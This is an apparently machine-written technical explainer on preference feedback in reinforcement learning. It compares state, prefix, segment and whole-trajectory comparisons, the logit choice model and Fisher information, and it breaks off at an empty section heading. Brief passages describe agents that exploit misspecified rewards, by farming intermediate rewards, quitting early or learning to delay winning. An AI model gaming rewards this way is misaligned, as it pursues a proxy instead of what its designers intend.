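# State-based and trajectory-based preference feedback in reinforcement learning

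## Learning a hidden reward from comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a system learns what a person wants by showing them two or more things it could do or make and asking them to pick the best. It fits a numerical model of the person's taste to the accumulated choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The broader term used today, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also covers feedback such as corrections and written advice. RLHF is known mostly for its use in training large language models.

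In a *state comparison*, the person sees one moment from each of several runs, all at the same step, and picks the best moment. In a *whole-trajectory comparison*, the person sees the complete runs and gives a single answer for the set. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) learn one user's taste to steer an image generator. Their proofs deal mainly with state comparisons, while in their experiments the user, or a program standing in for the user, compares partly built outputs.

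### A prompt as a sequence of decisions

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of a task that involves a sequence of choices. For example, a system might write a prompt for an image generator a few words at a time, starting with a subject, then adding a style and then a kind of light. Choosing the next phrase is an *action*. A *state* describes the situation at one step in enough detail that the state and the next action together determine the probabilities of what follows. In this example, the state can be the step number and the phrase just added, such as step 2 and "in watercolour".

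*Transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They are trivial for a prompt, since choosing a phrase always adds that phrase, but they matter for a robot whose wheels may slip when it drives forward. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps, here three. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; one policy might follow any subject with "in watercolour" nine times out of ten. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run, which here is a finished prompt. With ten phrases to choose from at each step, there are 30 states but 1,000 trajectories, and each further step multiplies the number of trajectories by ten.

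The modeller partly decides what counts as the state. Schacht and colleagues use only the step number as the state in their prompt-building task and attach the description to the chosen phrase. Taken literally, this would leave no differences to compare, because all runs are in the same state at step 2. They point out that the state can always include the last action, which solves the problem. For a language model, the state is usually all the text so far, so a single state already contains everything that led up to it.

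A *reward* $r(s)$ is a number that says how good a state is. The *return* of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h).$$

Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return. Many treatments shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but a three-step task doesn't need one.

### Why the reward is hidden, and why people compare

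In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function. This works for a board game but much less well for a household robot or a car in city traffic, two examples that Kaufmann and colleagues use to show how hard it is to define success with a formula. A slightly wrong formula can also cause problems. They describe agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or that quit a game early to avoid losing points. For personal taste, there isn't even a rough formula to start from. A user may know at a glance which of two pictures is nicer but be unable to state the rule. The reward is therefore *hidden*, meaning that the method assumes it exists but the user's answers are the only evidence of it.

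People use rating scales differently, which makes it hard to learn a hidden reward by asking for scores. In a study of expert aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of ones and fives ranged from 10% to 81%. A 4 from one annotator can therefore mean something different from a 4 from another. The annotators' rankings agreed more closely when they chose between pairs instead.

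*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found that people's direct comparisons were more accurate than comparisons derived from their numerical scores. The study ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Each person was randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, and the researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons. Direct comparison was faster and had lower error in all seven tasks. The error was 17% against 46% for distances between cities, and 6% against 18% for areas of circles. People apparently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting, so their scores may not contain all the information in their direct comparisons, even though a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, a choice between two options yields only one bit, and scores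 can be sorted to produce comparisons.

However, comparing helped less on the two tasks that depended on opinion, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results. These had no correct answer, so "error" meant disagreement between people, and comparing lowered it by only two and five percentage points. These tasks are probably closer to what a system that learns taste has to do. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) gives some further support for comparing on a subjective task, where eight participants were quicker and more consistent when they compared.

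A comparison carries less information than a score, so its lower noise has to make up for the difference. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, when questions are spread evenly over the items and there are enough answers, comparisons give a smaller worst-case error than scores if their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores. The threshold does not depend on the number of items or answers.

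### A linear reward

A few dozen answers cannot pin down an arbitrary function, so the reward needs a restricted form. Schacht and colleagues assume a linear one:

$$r(s) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(s) = \theta^*_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + \theta^*_d\phi_d(s).$$

The *features* $\phi(s)$ are $d$ numbers, known in advance, that describe the state. The system has to learn the *parameters* $\theta^*$, which are the weights this user puts on the features. The asterisk marks the true values, and $\hat\theta$ is the estimate.

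Suppose there are two features, warmth of colour and painted look, and a user with $\theta^* = (2, 1)$, who cares twice as much about warmth as about a painted look. The phrase "in bright sunshine" has features (1, 0) and so reward 2. "In watercolour" has (0, 1) and reward 1, and "under grey cloud" has (0, 0) and reward 0. Real systems don't use hand-made features like these. Schacht and colleagues take theirs from CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a common space so that related ones lie close together. Each phrase becomes a vector of 768 numbers, most of which have no plain meaning.

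The linear model above cannot represent a user who likes warm colours only up to a point, unless someone adds a feature, such as warmth squared, that can express the turning point. Kaufmann and colleagues note that most recent work has moved to neural networks for this reason. Linear models are now used mainly in work that aims to prove theoretical results.

### From rewards to choices

Users are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives probabilities. Under the *logit choice model*, a user who sees $K$ options $x_1, \dots, x_K$ picks option $x_q$ with probability

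$$P(x_q \text{ is best}) = \frac{\exp(\theta^* \cdot \phi(x_q))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\theta^* \cdot \phi(x_k))}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. With $K = 2$ this is the *Bradley-Terry model*. For "in bright sunshine" against "under grey cloud" the hidden values are 2 and 0, and

$$P(\text{sunshine}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1} \approx 0.88.$$

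So the user picks the cloud about one time in eight, despite liking it less.

One way to derive the formula is to assume that the user perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whichever option looks best at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities exactly match the logit formula. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model, which is closely related.

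The choice probability depends only on the difference between the two options' values. Adding 5 to both leaves it at 0.88, so comparisons can't reveal whether a user loves both pictures or merely tolerates them. The overall size of $\theta^*$ is also ambiguous, because large weights may mean that the user has strong tastes or just that they answer consistently. Some versions of the model represent consistency separately by multiplying the values by a "rationality coefficient", but as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, this coefficient can't be recovered without calibration against a known reward.

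With more than two options, the model has a known weakness. If a third phrase, "in bright sunlight", is added, also with value 2, the cloud's probability drops from 0.12 to 0.06, even though the new phrase is almost a copy of an existing option. One would expect the two sunny phrases to share the original sunny phrase's probability, leaving the cloud's unchanged. The formula can't do that because it keeps the odds between any two options the same whatever else is on the screen. Some choice models correct for similar options, but the logit model remains the most common, partly because its formula is easy to work with.

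### Estimating the weights

*Maximum likelihood estimation* runs the choice model backwards. For any candidate $\theta$, the model gives the probability of each answer that the user actually gave. The estimate is the candidate under which those answers, taken together, are most probable. In practice one adds the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracts a *ridge penalty*, which grows with the squared length of $\theta$:

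$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \left[ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(c_n) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \right].$$

Here $c_n$ is the option chosen in answer $n$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every local maximum of the expression is also a global maximum, and for any positive $\lambda$ there is exactly one, which standard software finds easily.

If the user has chosen sunshine over cloud once and the system knows nothing else, a larger weight on warmth always makes that answer more probable, so without a penalty the estimate grows without bound. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it stops at about 1.63, and with $\lambda = 1$ at about 0.40. Both are below the example's true weight of 2 because the penalty pulls the estimate toward zero. This pull is strong when there are few answers and weakens as they accumulate.

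Schacht and colleagues prove a bound on the error of $\hat\theta$ assuming, among other things, that $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 \le 1/\lambda$, meaning that the true weights are small enough for the penalty not to overwhelm them. Their simulated users have weight vectors of length 1, but the simulations use $\lambda = 100$, for which the assumption allows a length of at most 0.1. The bound as stated therefore doesn't apply to those simulations.

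### The two questions on one pair of prompts

The choice model needs a feature vector for each option, and so far only states have one. The assumption of *additive features* supplies it for sequences: the features of a trajectory are the sum of the features of its states,

$$\phi(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \phi(s_h).$$

The return $R(\tau)$ therefore equals $\theta^* \cdot \phi(\tau)$. Both kinds of question then depend on the same weights, so answers about whole trajectories also give information about the rewards of single states.

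Nothing guarantees this additivity. A user may like "in watercolour" and "as a photograph" separately but find a prompt with both a mess. Schacht and colleagues say that the features of a partial prompt need not be sums. In their experiments, the features generally can't be sums, because the CLIP vectors all have length 1, and two such vectors add up to a third only if the angle between them is exactly 120 degrees.

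Under this assumption, here are two short trajectories for the user with $\theta^* = (2, 1)$. "A wheat field" has features (0.5, 0), and "a harbour" and "as a photograph" both have (0, 0).

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | "a harbour" | "a wheat field" | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Step 2 | "in watercolour" | "as a photograph" | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
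| Step 3 | "under grey cloud" | "in bright sunshine" | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Whole prompt | all three phrases | all three phrases | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |

In state comparisons, the user judges each of the first three rows separately, and the most likely answers are B, A, B. In a whole-trajectory comparison, the user judges only the last row, and the most likely answer is B. That answer reflects only the total, so it doesn't show the user's liking for watercolour, which appears at step 2.

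Consider a second user with $\theta^* = (0, -2)$, who doesn't care about warmth and dislikes anything that looks painted. For this user the whole prompts are worth −2 and 0, so the chance of picking B is again 0.88. The system therefore cannot tell the two users apart by repeating the whole-trajectory question about this pair. State comparisons separate them at step 2, where the second user picks the photograph with probability 0.88 and the first with probability 0.27. A different pair of complete prompts would also separate them, but the system would have to find it. State comparisons, however, require three answers instead of one, and at step 3 the user has to judge a grey sky without the watercolour harbour underneath it.

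## What the user is asked to compare

A system can ask the user to compare single states, whole trajectories, or something in between, such as part of each trajectory. It can also ask about actions instead of states. These choices determine how many answers a set of trajectories yields. They also affect how the user interprets the question, and a system that misjudges that interpretation can learn the wrong reward from honest answers.

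### Four protocols

In each of the four protocols below, the system generates a set of $K$ trajectories, each $H$ steps long, and asks the user to pick the best of $K$ options. It does this for $T$ sets. The protocols differ in what counts as an option.

In *state comparisons*, the user makes one choice at every step, which gives $H$ answers per set. The user does not see what came earlier in each run.

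For *prefix comparisons*, the system shows everything from step 1 up to the current step. This also gives $H$ answers per set. Schacht and colleagues, who call it truncated trajectory feedback, consider it the more practical of the two. In their main experiments, an image generator turns each partial prompt into a picture, and the simulated user chooses among four pictures at each of six steps. A prefix comparison is the same as a state comparison at step 1 and the same as a whole-trajectory comparison at step $H$, so a full set of prefix answers always includes the whole-trajectory answer.

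For *segment comparisons*, the system shows a stretch of consecutive steps from each trajectory. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places segments between single states and full episodes, and illustrates the levels with a household robot whose owner can mark individual actions as correct in an app, praise the way it folded something, or say that today's folding went better than last week's. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reports that Christiano and colleagues, who introduced deep neural networks as reward models in 2017, used segments because they take less effort to judge than full runs. If a system cuts each trajectory into non-overlapping segments of $M$ steps, it gets $H/M$ answers per set. It can also ask about only a few segments, or about overlapping ones, so the number of answers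 per set is not fixed.

In *whole-trajectory comparisons*, the user gives one answer per set of $K$ trajectories. Theoretical work usually takes $K = 2$. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the learner receives one trajectory from each of two policies in each round, and one binary answer.

The two prompts from the previous section show how the cut changes the answer. Prompt A is "a harbour, in watercolour, under grey cloud", and prompt B is "a wheat field, as a photograph, in bright sunshine". The user has $\theta^* = (2, 1)$, and features are additive.

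| What the user compares | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, step 1 only | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Prefix, steps 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Prefix, steps 1 to 3 (the whole prompt) | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Segment, steps 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |

In the state comparison at step 2, this user picks the photograph with probability 0.27. In the prefix comparison at the same step, the probability is 0.5, because the more appealing wheat field makes up for the less appealing photograph. The second user from the earlier example, who only dislikes painted looks, picks B with probability 0.88 in both comparisons. Prefix comparisons can therefore also tell the two users apart at step 2, though the difference between their probabilities is smaller.

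A prefix gives the user context that a state alone lacks. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a compromise from 2021 in which the system queries the user about single steps but groups the queries by episode, so the user can see how the steps belong together.

### Counting answers or counting sets

After $T$ sets, a system that uses state or prefix comparisons has $T \times H$ answers, while one that uses whole-trajectory comparisons has $T$. Claims that one kind of question needs less data than another therefore depend on whether data is counted in sets or answers.

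Schacht and colleagues train on up to 50 sets in the experiment where a language model plays the user. Each set has six steps, so 50 sets give 300 answers. A whole-trajectory method would get only 50 answers from the same sets. To get 300, it would need 300 sets, which means 1,200 trajectories instead of 200. This difference doesn't affect their results, since they compare planned questions with random ones and both get six answers per set. It would matter in a comparison with a whole-trajectory method.

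Whether to count sets or answers depends on which resource is limited. For a robot, each trajectory may take minutes of running time and cause some wear on the machine, so it makes sense to count sets. For images, the prefix protocol needs a picture for every partial prompt, so it uses 24 pictures per set, while the whole-trajectory protocol uses four. Both protocols need 1,200 pictures to collect 300 answers, so the number of answers is the fairer unit.

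Answers can also differ in how long they take. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a single video-game frame, which can be easier to judge than a full video. If the user's time is the main constraint, it would be better to count seconds than answers. $H$ answers about one set also don't necessarily provide $H$ times as much information about the reward as one answer.

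### Comparing actions in one state

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) divides preferences into three types: between trajectories, between states and between actions. In an *action comparison*, the state is fixed and the user chooses what the system should do next. For example, the user sees "a harbour, in watercolour" and chooses between adding "under grey cloud" and adding "in bright sunshine". In a state comparison, the options come from different runs and may have only the step number in common.

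It is easy to confuse the two because a state can include the last action. An action comparison is then a comparison of two states, $(s,a_1)$ and $(s,a_2)$, that share the same $s$. This restriction has a cost. Suppose the reward has one part that depends only on the state and another that depends on the action too:

$$r(s,a) = u(s) + v(s,a).$$

If the user judges by immediate reward, the answer to an action comparison depends on

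$$r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2) = v(s,a_1) - v(s,a_2),$$

and $u(s)$ drops out. The owner of a robot vacuum could say, for every room, whether it should clean or wait, and the system would still not know which room she would rather have it in. Wirth and colleagues make a similar point when they call state preferences more informative because they relate different parts of the state space to each other.

The term "state-wise" is also confusing, because some papers use it for comparisons between actions. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) studies "state-wise preference-based MDPs", using the example of a recommendation page that shows a user two items and records which one she clicks. At each step, the learner observes the current state (the user's context) and picks two *arms* (items) to show. It then observes which arm wins and moves to a next state that may depend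 on both. There is only one trajectory, and it produces $H$ answers, one per step.

The model doesn't assume a hidden reward. Preferences may be cyclic (users choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) and may change arbitrarily between episodes. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore rate each arm by its *Borda score*, which is essentially its probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from all arms in that state. An arm that wins 70% of the time against one rival, 40% against another and, by convention, 50% against itself wins about 53% on average. The loss for showing a pair is the probability of losing to a random opponent, averaged over the pair's two arms. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy.

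Their main guarantee applies when the transition probabilities are known. With $S$ states, $m$ arms and $T$ episodes, the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case is of order

$$\min\{HT,\ (H^3 S m)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. They prove this from both sides, with an algorithm that achieves it and a family of problems on which no algorithm can do better. Since $T^{2/3}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the regret per episode goes to zero, but slowly: halving it takes eight times as many episodes. Having to learn the transition probabilities as well adds only terms that grow more slowly with $T$.

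If the pair on screen did not affect the next state, $H^3$ would become $H^2$, so with eight steps the regret would be about half as large. The difference comes from exploration: to estimate the scores, the algorithm sometimes shows a random pair, which can leave the user somewhere bad for the rest of the episode. In the problems used to prove the lower bound, every informative comparison has this effect.

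Tsuchiya and colleagues also say that this kind of feedback and trajectory comparisons are "not directly reducible to each other". This seems to contradict Wirth and colleagues, who write that all preferences can formally be mapped to trajectory preferences. In their mapping, a preference for $a_1$ over $a_2$ in state $s$ becomes a preference for the one-step trajectory $(s, a_1)$ over $(s, a_2)$.

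I think the two claims are about different things.

The mapping shows that one notation can record both kinds of answer. Tsuchiya and colleagues compare learning problems, which also depend on how the questions arise. On their recommendation page, both items shape a single run, so there is no second run to compare it with. Conversely, a single preference between two complete runs doesn't show which item the user preferred at each step. Their claim rests on this difference between the protocols, and they don't list a formal impossibility theorem among their results.

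### Better now, or better to continue from

Suppose a user sees states A and B and picks A. She may mean that A is better as it stands, or that A is a better place to continue from. On the *immediate reading* she compares $r(A)$ with $r(B)$. On the *long-term reading* she compares $V^\pi(A)$ with $V^\pi(B)$, where

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=h}^{H} r(s_j) \,\middle|\, s_h = s,\ \pi\right]$$

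is the expected sum of rewards from state $s$ at step $h$ to the end, when policy $\pi$ makes the remaining choices. The logit choice model works with either quantity in the exponent. The answer itself is just "A" in both cases.

Chess players have long annotated games with one set of symbols for moves and another for positions. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) proposed using these annotated games as feedback for learning systems. The move symbols form a six-level scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. The position symbols range from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. Both scales are only ordinal. For example, a position where White "has the upper hand" is better for White than one where White "is better", but the symbols don't indicate how much better.

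Fürnkranz and colleagues warn that marks for moves and marks for positions are "not interchangeable", although good moves tend to lead to good positions. A brilliant move may be the only way to avoid immediate defeat and still leave the player in a poor position. A move can also be bad because it misses a checkmate, even though the resulting position is fine. In the game they reproduce, Black is already in difficulty at move 13 and plays a queen move that the annotator marks with a "?". The annotator suggests a somewhat better pawn move, but White has the upper hand at the end of that line too.

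A move's grade can be read as an evaluation of the trajectory that starts with that move, and a position's grade as an evaluation of the trajectory that led to it. A position's grade then resembles the answer to a prefix comparison. So a user who looks at a state might be judging the state itself, the trajectory that led to it, or the trajectories that could follow.

Wirth and colleagues apply the distinction between short-term and long-term judgements to both states and actions. The two kinds of judgement call for different algorithms. If the user's judgements are long-term, the system doesn't need to add them up over time. It can pick the preferred action in each state, or steer toward the preferred next state if it knows the transition probabilities. If the judgements are short-term, the system has to plan ahead, because a good state now may lead to bad ones later.

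Immediate judgements that only rank states don't show how much better one state is than another. Someone who ranks three states as best, middling and worst hasn't said whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to the middling one. Two studies of learning from advice also found feedback about immediate rewards difficult to use.

The logit choice model avoids this problem by using how often the user picks each option as well as which one she usually picks. If she chooses the best state over the middling one 73% of the time and over the worst one 88% of the time, the gaps in value are 1 and 2. A run with one visit to the best state and one to the worst is then worth as much as two visits to the middling state. Comparisons between states leave an unknown constant in the values, but this doesn't affect the ranking of trajectories of length $H$ because it adds the same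 amount to each. The argument depends on the logit model being right about how inconsistency relates to value, though, and if a user always answers a comparison the same way, her answers show only the order of the states.

Long-term judgements pose a different problem because the user has to predict the future. Wirth and colleagues consider action comparisons demanding for this reason, state comparisons slightly less so, and trajectory comparisons arguably the least demanding, because the user can see the outcome. This ranking is based on the structure of the tasks, and whether people actually make one kind of comparison more reliably is an empirical question. Trajectory comparisons also shift work to the algorithm, which must determine which states or actions were responsible for the user's preference. This is called the *credit assignment problem*.

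A long-term judgement also depends on who makes the remaining choices. A chess position with a hidden winning combination is excellent for a grandmaster but may be useless for a beginner. According to Wirth and colleagues, Fürnkranz and colleagues remove this ambiguity by specifying the policy that makes those choices. The system tries each action in a state, follows a known policy from there, and derives the action preferences from the resulting trajectories. However, this means the user has to look at trajectories again.

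### A queen sacrifice

In a well-known chess combination, White moves the queen next to the black king, where a black rook has to capture it. The rook then blocks the king's last escape square, and White's knight gives checkmate on the next move. Position A is the position just after the capture. In position B, White still has the queen and the game is level.

If the user is judging a position's immediate value, a natural measure is material, the total value of each side's pieces. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) includes material among its chess concepts, taking it from an older version of the Stockfish engine, which assigns each piece a preset value that depends on the phase of the game. Position A is terrible for White by that measure, but virtually won if the user is judging long-term value.

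Suppose losing the queen has reward −2 and giving checkmate has reward 5, on the scale of the logit model. Position B has reward 0 and leads to no further rewards or penalties.

| Reading | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better now | −2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Better to continue from | −2 + 5 = 3 | 0 | 0.95 |

A system that expects immediate judgements but receives long-term ones would treat losing the queen as good for White. Adding up the learned rewards then compounds the error, because each value already accounts for what happens later. Suppose the user gives a value of 5 to any position where White can force checkmate next move, and also to checkmate itself. Over three steps, a plan that keeps threatening checkmate without delivering it scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. If a finished game earns nothing more, a plan that threatens once and then delivers checkmate scores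 only 5 + 5 = 10, so the system would learn to put off winning.

The simplest remedy is to tell the user which reading to use. In one task, *ChessQA* (2025), a test of how well language models understand chess, asks the model to evaluate a position and explicitly tells it to consider the likely moves ahead as well as the current board. Schacht and colleagues ask their simulated user to pick the picture that best fits a described style, which points to the immediate reading. Without such an instruction, a person choosing between pictures of a half-finished prompt could reasonably pick the less attractive one because it seems a better basis for what she has in mind.

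### When the state contains the whole history

The difference between state and prefix comparisons depends on what the modeller includes in the state. When the state is all the text so far, as it usually is for a language model, comparing two states is the same as comparing two prefixes.

The same definition works for any task. The earlier user likes "in watercolour" and "as a photograph" separately but hates them together. If the state is only the latest phrase, no single reward for "as a photograph" can fit those preferences. Defining the state as the whole prompt so far lets the reward depend on the combination.

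The cost is the number of states. With $n$ choices at each of $H$ steps, describing the state by the step and the latest choice gives $nH$ states. Describing it by the full history gives

$$n + n^2 + \dots + n^H.$$

With ten phrases to choose from at each of three steps, there are 1,110 states if a state records the full history, and 30 if it records only the latest phrase. Schacht and colleagues use about 5,000 phrases over six steps. If the phrases were spread evenly over the steps, there would be about 5,000 latest-phrase states and more than $10^{17}$ full histories. A user could compare only a tiny fraction of these histories, so the system has to generalize through features that capture the combinations that matter.

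Guarantees that depend on the number of states also weaken as that number grows. The bound of Tsuchiya and colleagues improves on the trivial bound $HT$ only once the number of episodes exceeds roughly $S \times m$, the number of states times the number of arms. With ten arms, this takes about 300 episodes for 30 states but 11,100 for 1,110 states. Schacht and colleagues plan their questions with one variable per state, step and policy, which becomes impossible for free text. In their text experiment, they instead train language models to generate the prompts, but the planning problem is then no longer convex, so they are not guaranteed to find the best plan.

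It is often enough to keep part of the history. For the user who dislikes mixed media, the state could record the latest phrase and whether the prompt already names a medium, which at most doubles the number of states. In some settings, the system can also ignore the history when it acts. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem called the Markov decision contest and proves that, in this problem, policies that depend only on the current state do as well as policies that use the full history.

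Putting the history into the state also changes what the sum of rewards measures. If every prefix has its own reward and the features are additive, the first phrase counts at every step and the last phrase only once. In the example, the prefixes of prompt A are worth 0, 1 and 1, and those of prompt B are worth 1, 1 and 3. The totals are 2 and 5, whereas the finished prompts are worth 1 and 3. A modeller who cares only about the finished prompt has to give the unfinished prefixes a reward of zero.

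For text, it is often natural to give a reward only for the finished answer, since half an answer is of little use. Two unfinished texts then have the same immediate reward, so a user asked to compare immediate rewards has no reason to prefer either. If she does prefer one, she is predicting how it will turn out.

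## How much one answer reveals about the reward

Even when a user understands a question as the system intends it, her answer may reveal little about her weights. If she almost always prefers sunshine to cloud, seeing her pick the sunny picture once more adds almost no information. *Fisher information* quantifies how much an answer reveals by measuring how strongly the probabilities of the possible answers depend on the weights. If two candidate weight vectors predict almost the same answers, the system needs many answers to choose between them.

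### The information in one choice

In a comparison between two options A and B, let $x = \phi(B) - \phi(A)$ be the difference between their features, and let $p$ be the probability that the user picks B. Under the logit choice model, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x})$. Write $y = 1$ if she picks B and $y = 0$ if she picks A. The logarithm of the probability of her answer is

$$y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

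and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $(y - p)\,x$. Statisticians call this gradient the *score*. It gives the direction and strength with which the answer pulls the estimate. If $p$ is 0.88 and she picks B, the pull along $x$ has strength 0.12. If she surprises the system and picks A, the pull has strength 0.88 in the opposite direction.

At the true weights the score averages zero, because $y$ is 1 with probability $p$. The Fisher information is the average of the score's outer product with itself:

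$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big]\,xx^\top = p(1-p)\,xx^\top.$$

Here $xx^\top$ is the $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $x_i x_j$. The same matrix describes how sharply the log-likelihood curves, so more information means a narrower peak around the best estimate.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 1/4, when the user is equally likely to pick either option, and it falls towards zero as her answer becomes predictable. The matrix $xx^\top$ determines which weights the answer gives information about. The information in a direction $u$ is $p(1-p)(u \cdot x)^2$, which is zero when $u$ is perpendicular to $x$, so a choice between two options gives information about only one combination of the weights.

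For "in bright sunshine" against "under grey cloud", $x = (1, 0)$ and $p = 0.88$, so the answer gives 0.105 units of information about the weight on warmth and none about the weight on painted looks. Information from separate answers adds up if the answers are independent once the options are fixed. They would not be independent if, for example, the user picked a favourite run at step 1 and stuck with it regardless. With many answers, the inverse of the total information approximates the variance of the estimate. About 38 answers to this question give a total of 4, and therefore a standard error of about 0.5 on a weight whose true value is 2. If the user were indifferent to warmth, 16 answers would give the same standard error.

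Slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* present Fisher information as the central tool for choosing which comparisons to show, because some are much more informative than others.

With $K$ options, Schacht and colleagues derive

$$I(\theta) = \sum_{q=1}^{K} p_q\,\phi_q\phi_q^\top - \bar\phi\,\bar\phi^\top, \qquad \bar\phi = \sum_{q=1}^{K} p_q\,\phi_q,$$

where $p_q$ is the probability of picking option $q$ and $\phi_q$ is its feature vector. This is the covariance matrix of the features of whichever option the user picks. An equivalent form adds up the pairs on the screen,

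$$I(\theta) = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,(\phi_i - \phi_j)(\phi_i - \phi_j)^\top,$$

and with $K = 2$ it becomes the earlier formula.

Suppose the user with $\theta^* = (2, 1)$ chooses among sunshine, watercolour and cloud. Her probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the information matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.223 & -0.163 \\ -0.163 & 0.185 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This answer gives information about both weights, but about nine times as much in the direction $(1,-1)$, their difference, as in the direction $(1,1)$, their sum. The most likely answers are sunshine and watercolour, and a choice between those two depends only on the difference.

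An answer among $K$ options gives information about the reward along at most $K-1$ directions in feature space. Schacht and colleagues use 768 features and four options, so each answer covers at most three directions. The 300 answers from 50 of their sets could cover all 768, whereas 50 whole-trajectory answers could cover at most 150. The ridge penalty sets the estimate to zero in any direction that no answer covers.

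### When differences cancel

The formulas apply to both states and whole trajectories. With additive features, the difference between two trajectories is the sum of their differences at each step. The two examples below, on cancellation and saturation, are direct calculations from the formulas, not published results.

Prompt A adds "in bright sunshine" and then "in watercolour", so it visits features (1, 0) and then (0, 1). Prompt B adds the same phrases in the reverse order. Let $v = (1, -1)$. Subtracting B from A gives $v$ at step 1 and $-v$ at step 2. The sign makes no difference to the outer product, so for a user who likes the two phrases equally, each state comparison gives $\tfrac14 vv^\top$ and the two together give

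$$\tfrac14 vv^\top + \tfrac14 vv^\top = \tfrac12 vv^\top.$$

In the whole-trajectory comparison, the difference is $v - v = 0$, so the information is zero. This is true no matter how strongly the user prefers one phrase to the other or how often the system repeats the question.

The user picks each complete prompt with probability 1/2 under every possible $\theta$, so her answer doesn't favour one value of $\theta$ over another. An answer is useful only if its probability changes with the weights. A rule based only on uncertainty would still rate this question as highly as any, because the system cannot predict her answer at all.

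The state comparisons are incomplete too, because they give information about $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ but none about $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. Comparing either phrase with a neutral one, such as "under grey cloud", would provide the missing information.

Cancellation can occur in any problem where the order of events doesn't affect the total. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe each trajectory by how often it visits each state-action pair, so two runs that visit the same pairs equally often have identical features. They point out that the learner is judged on the quality of both runs but gets information only from the difference between them. Several proofs about learning from numerical rewards fail here because they rely on a bound that assumes the learner gets information about every observed feature vector.

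### Credit assignment as missing information

Cancellation is the extreme case of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of tracing a preference between trajectories to particular steps. An answer comparing whole trajectories usually gives some information about the reward, but many ways of dividing the total reward difference among the steps fit that answer equally well.

In the first section's example, subtracting the harbour prompt's features from the wheat-field prompt's gives $(1.5, -1)$, and the user with $\theta^* = (2, 1)$ usually picks the wheat field. If that choice is the only answer, the penalized estimate has to be a multiple of $(1.5, -1)$, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is about $(0.43, -0.28)$. The negative second weight implies that she dislikes painted pictures, when in fact she likes them. She chose the wheat field despite its being a photograph, but one answer doesn't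 show whether that counted for or against it.

If she gives her most likely answer to each of the three state comparisons of the same prompts, the estimate is about $(0.57, 0.40)$, with both signs right. She gives this set of answers only 47% of the time, and if she picks the photograph at step 2, the sign of the second weight is wrong here too. More answers at step 2 would correct that error, whereas each repeat of the whole-trajectory question moves the estimate along the same line.

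A second pair of trajectories, with difference $(1.5, 1)$, would also help because it gives information in a new direction. The algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues combines comparisons in this way. It keeps a probability distribution over the reward of every state-action pair and updates it after each comparison between two trajectories. As comparisons accumulate, the distribution narrows in the directions they cover.

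### When answers become too predictable

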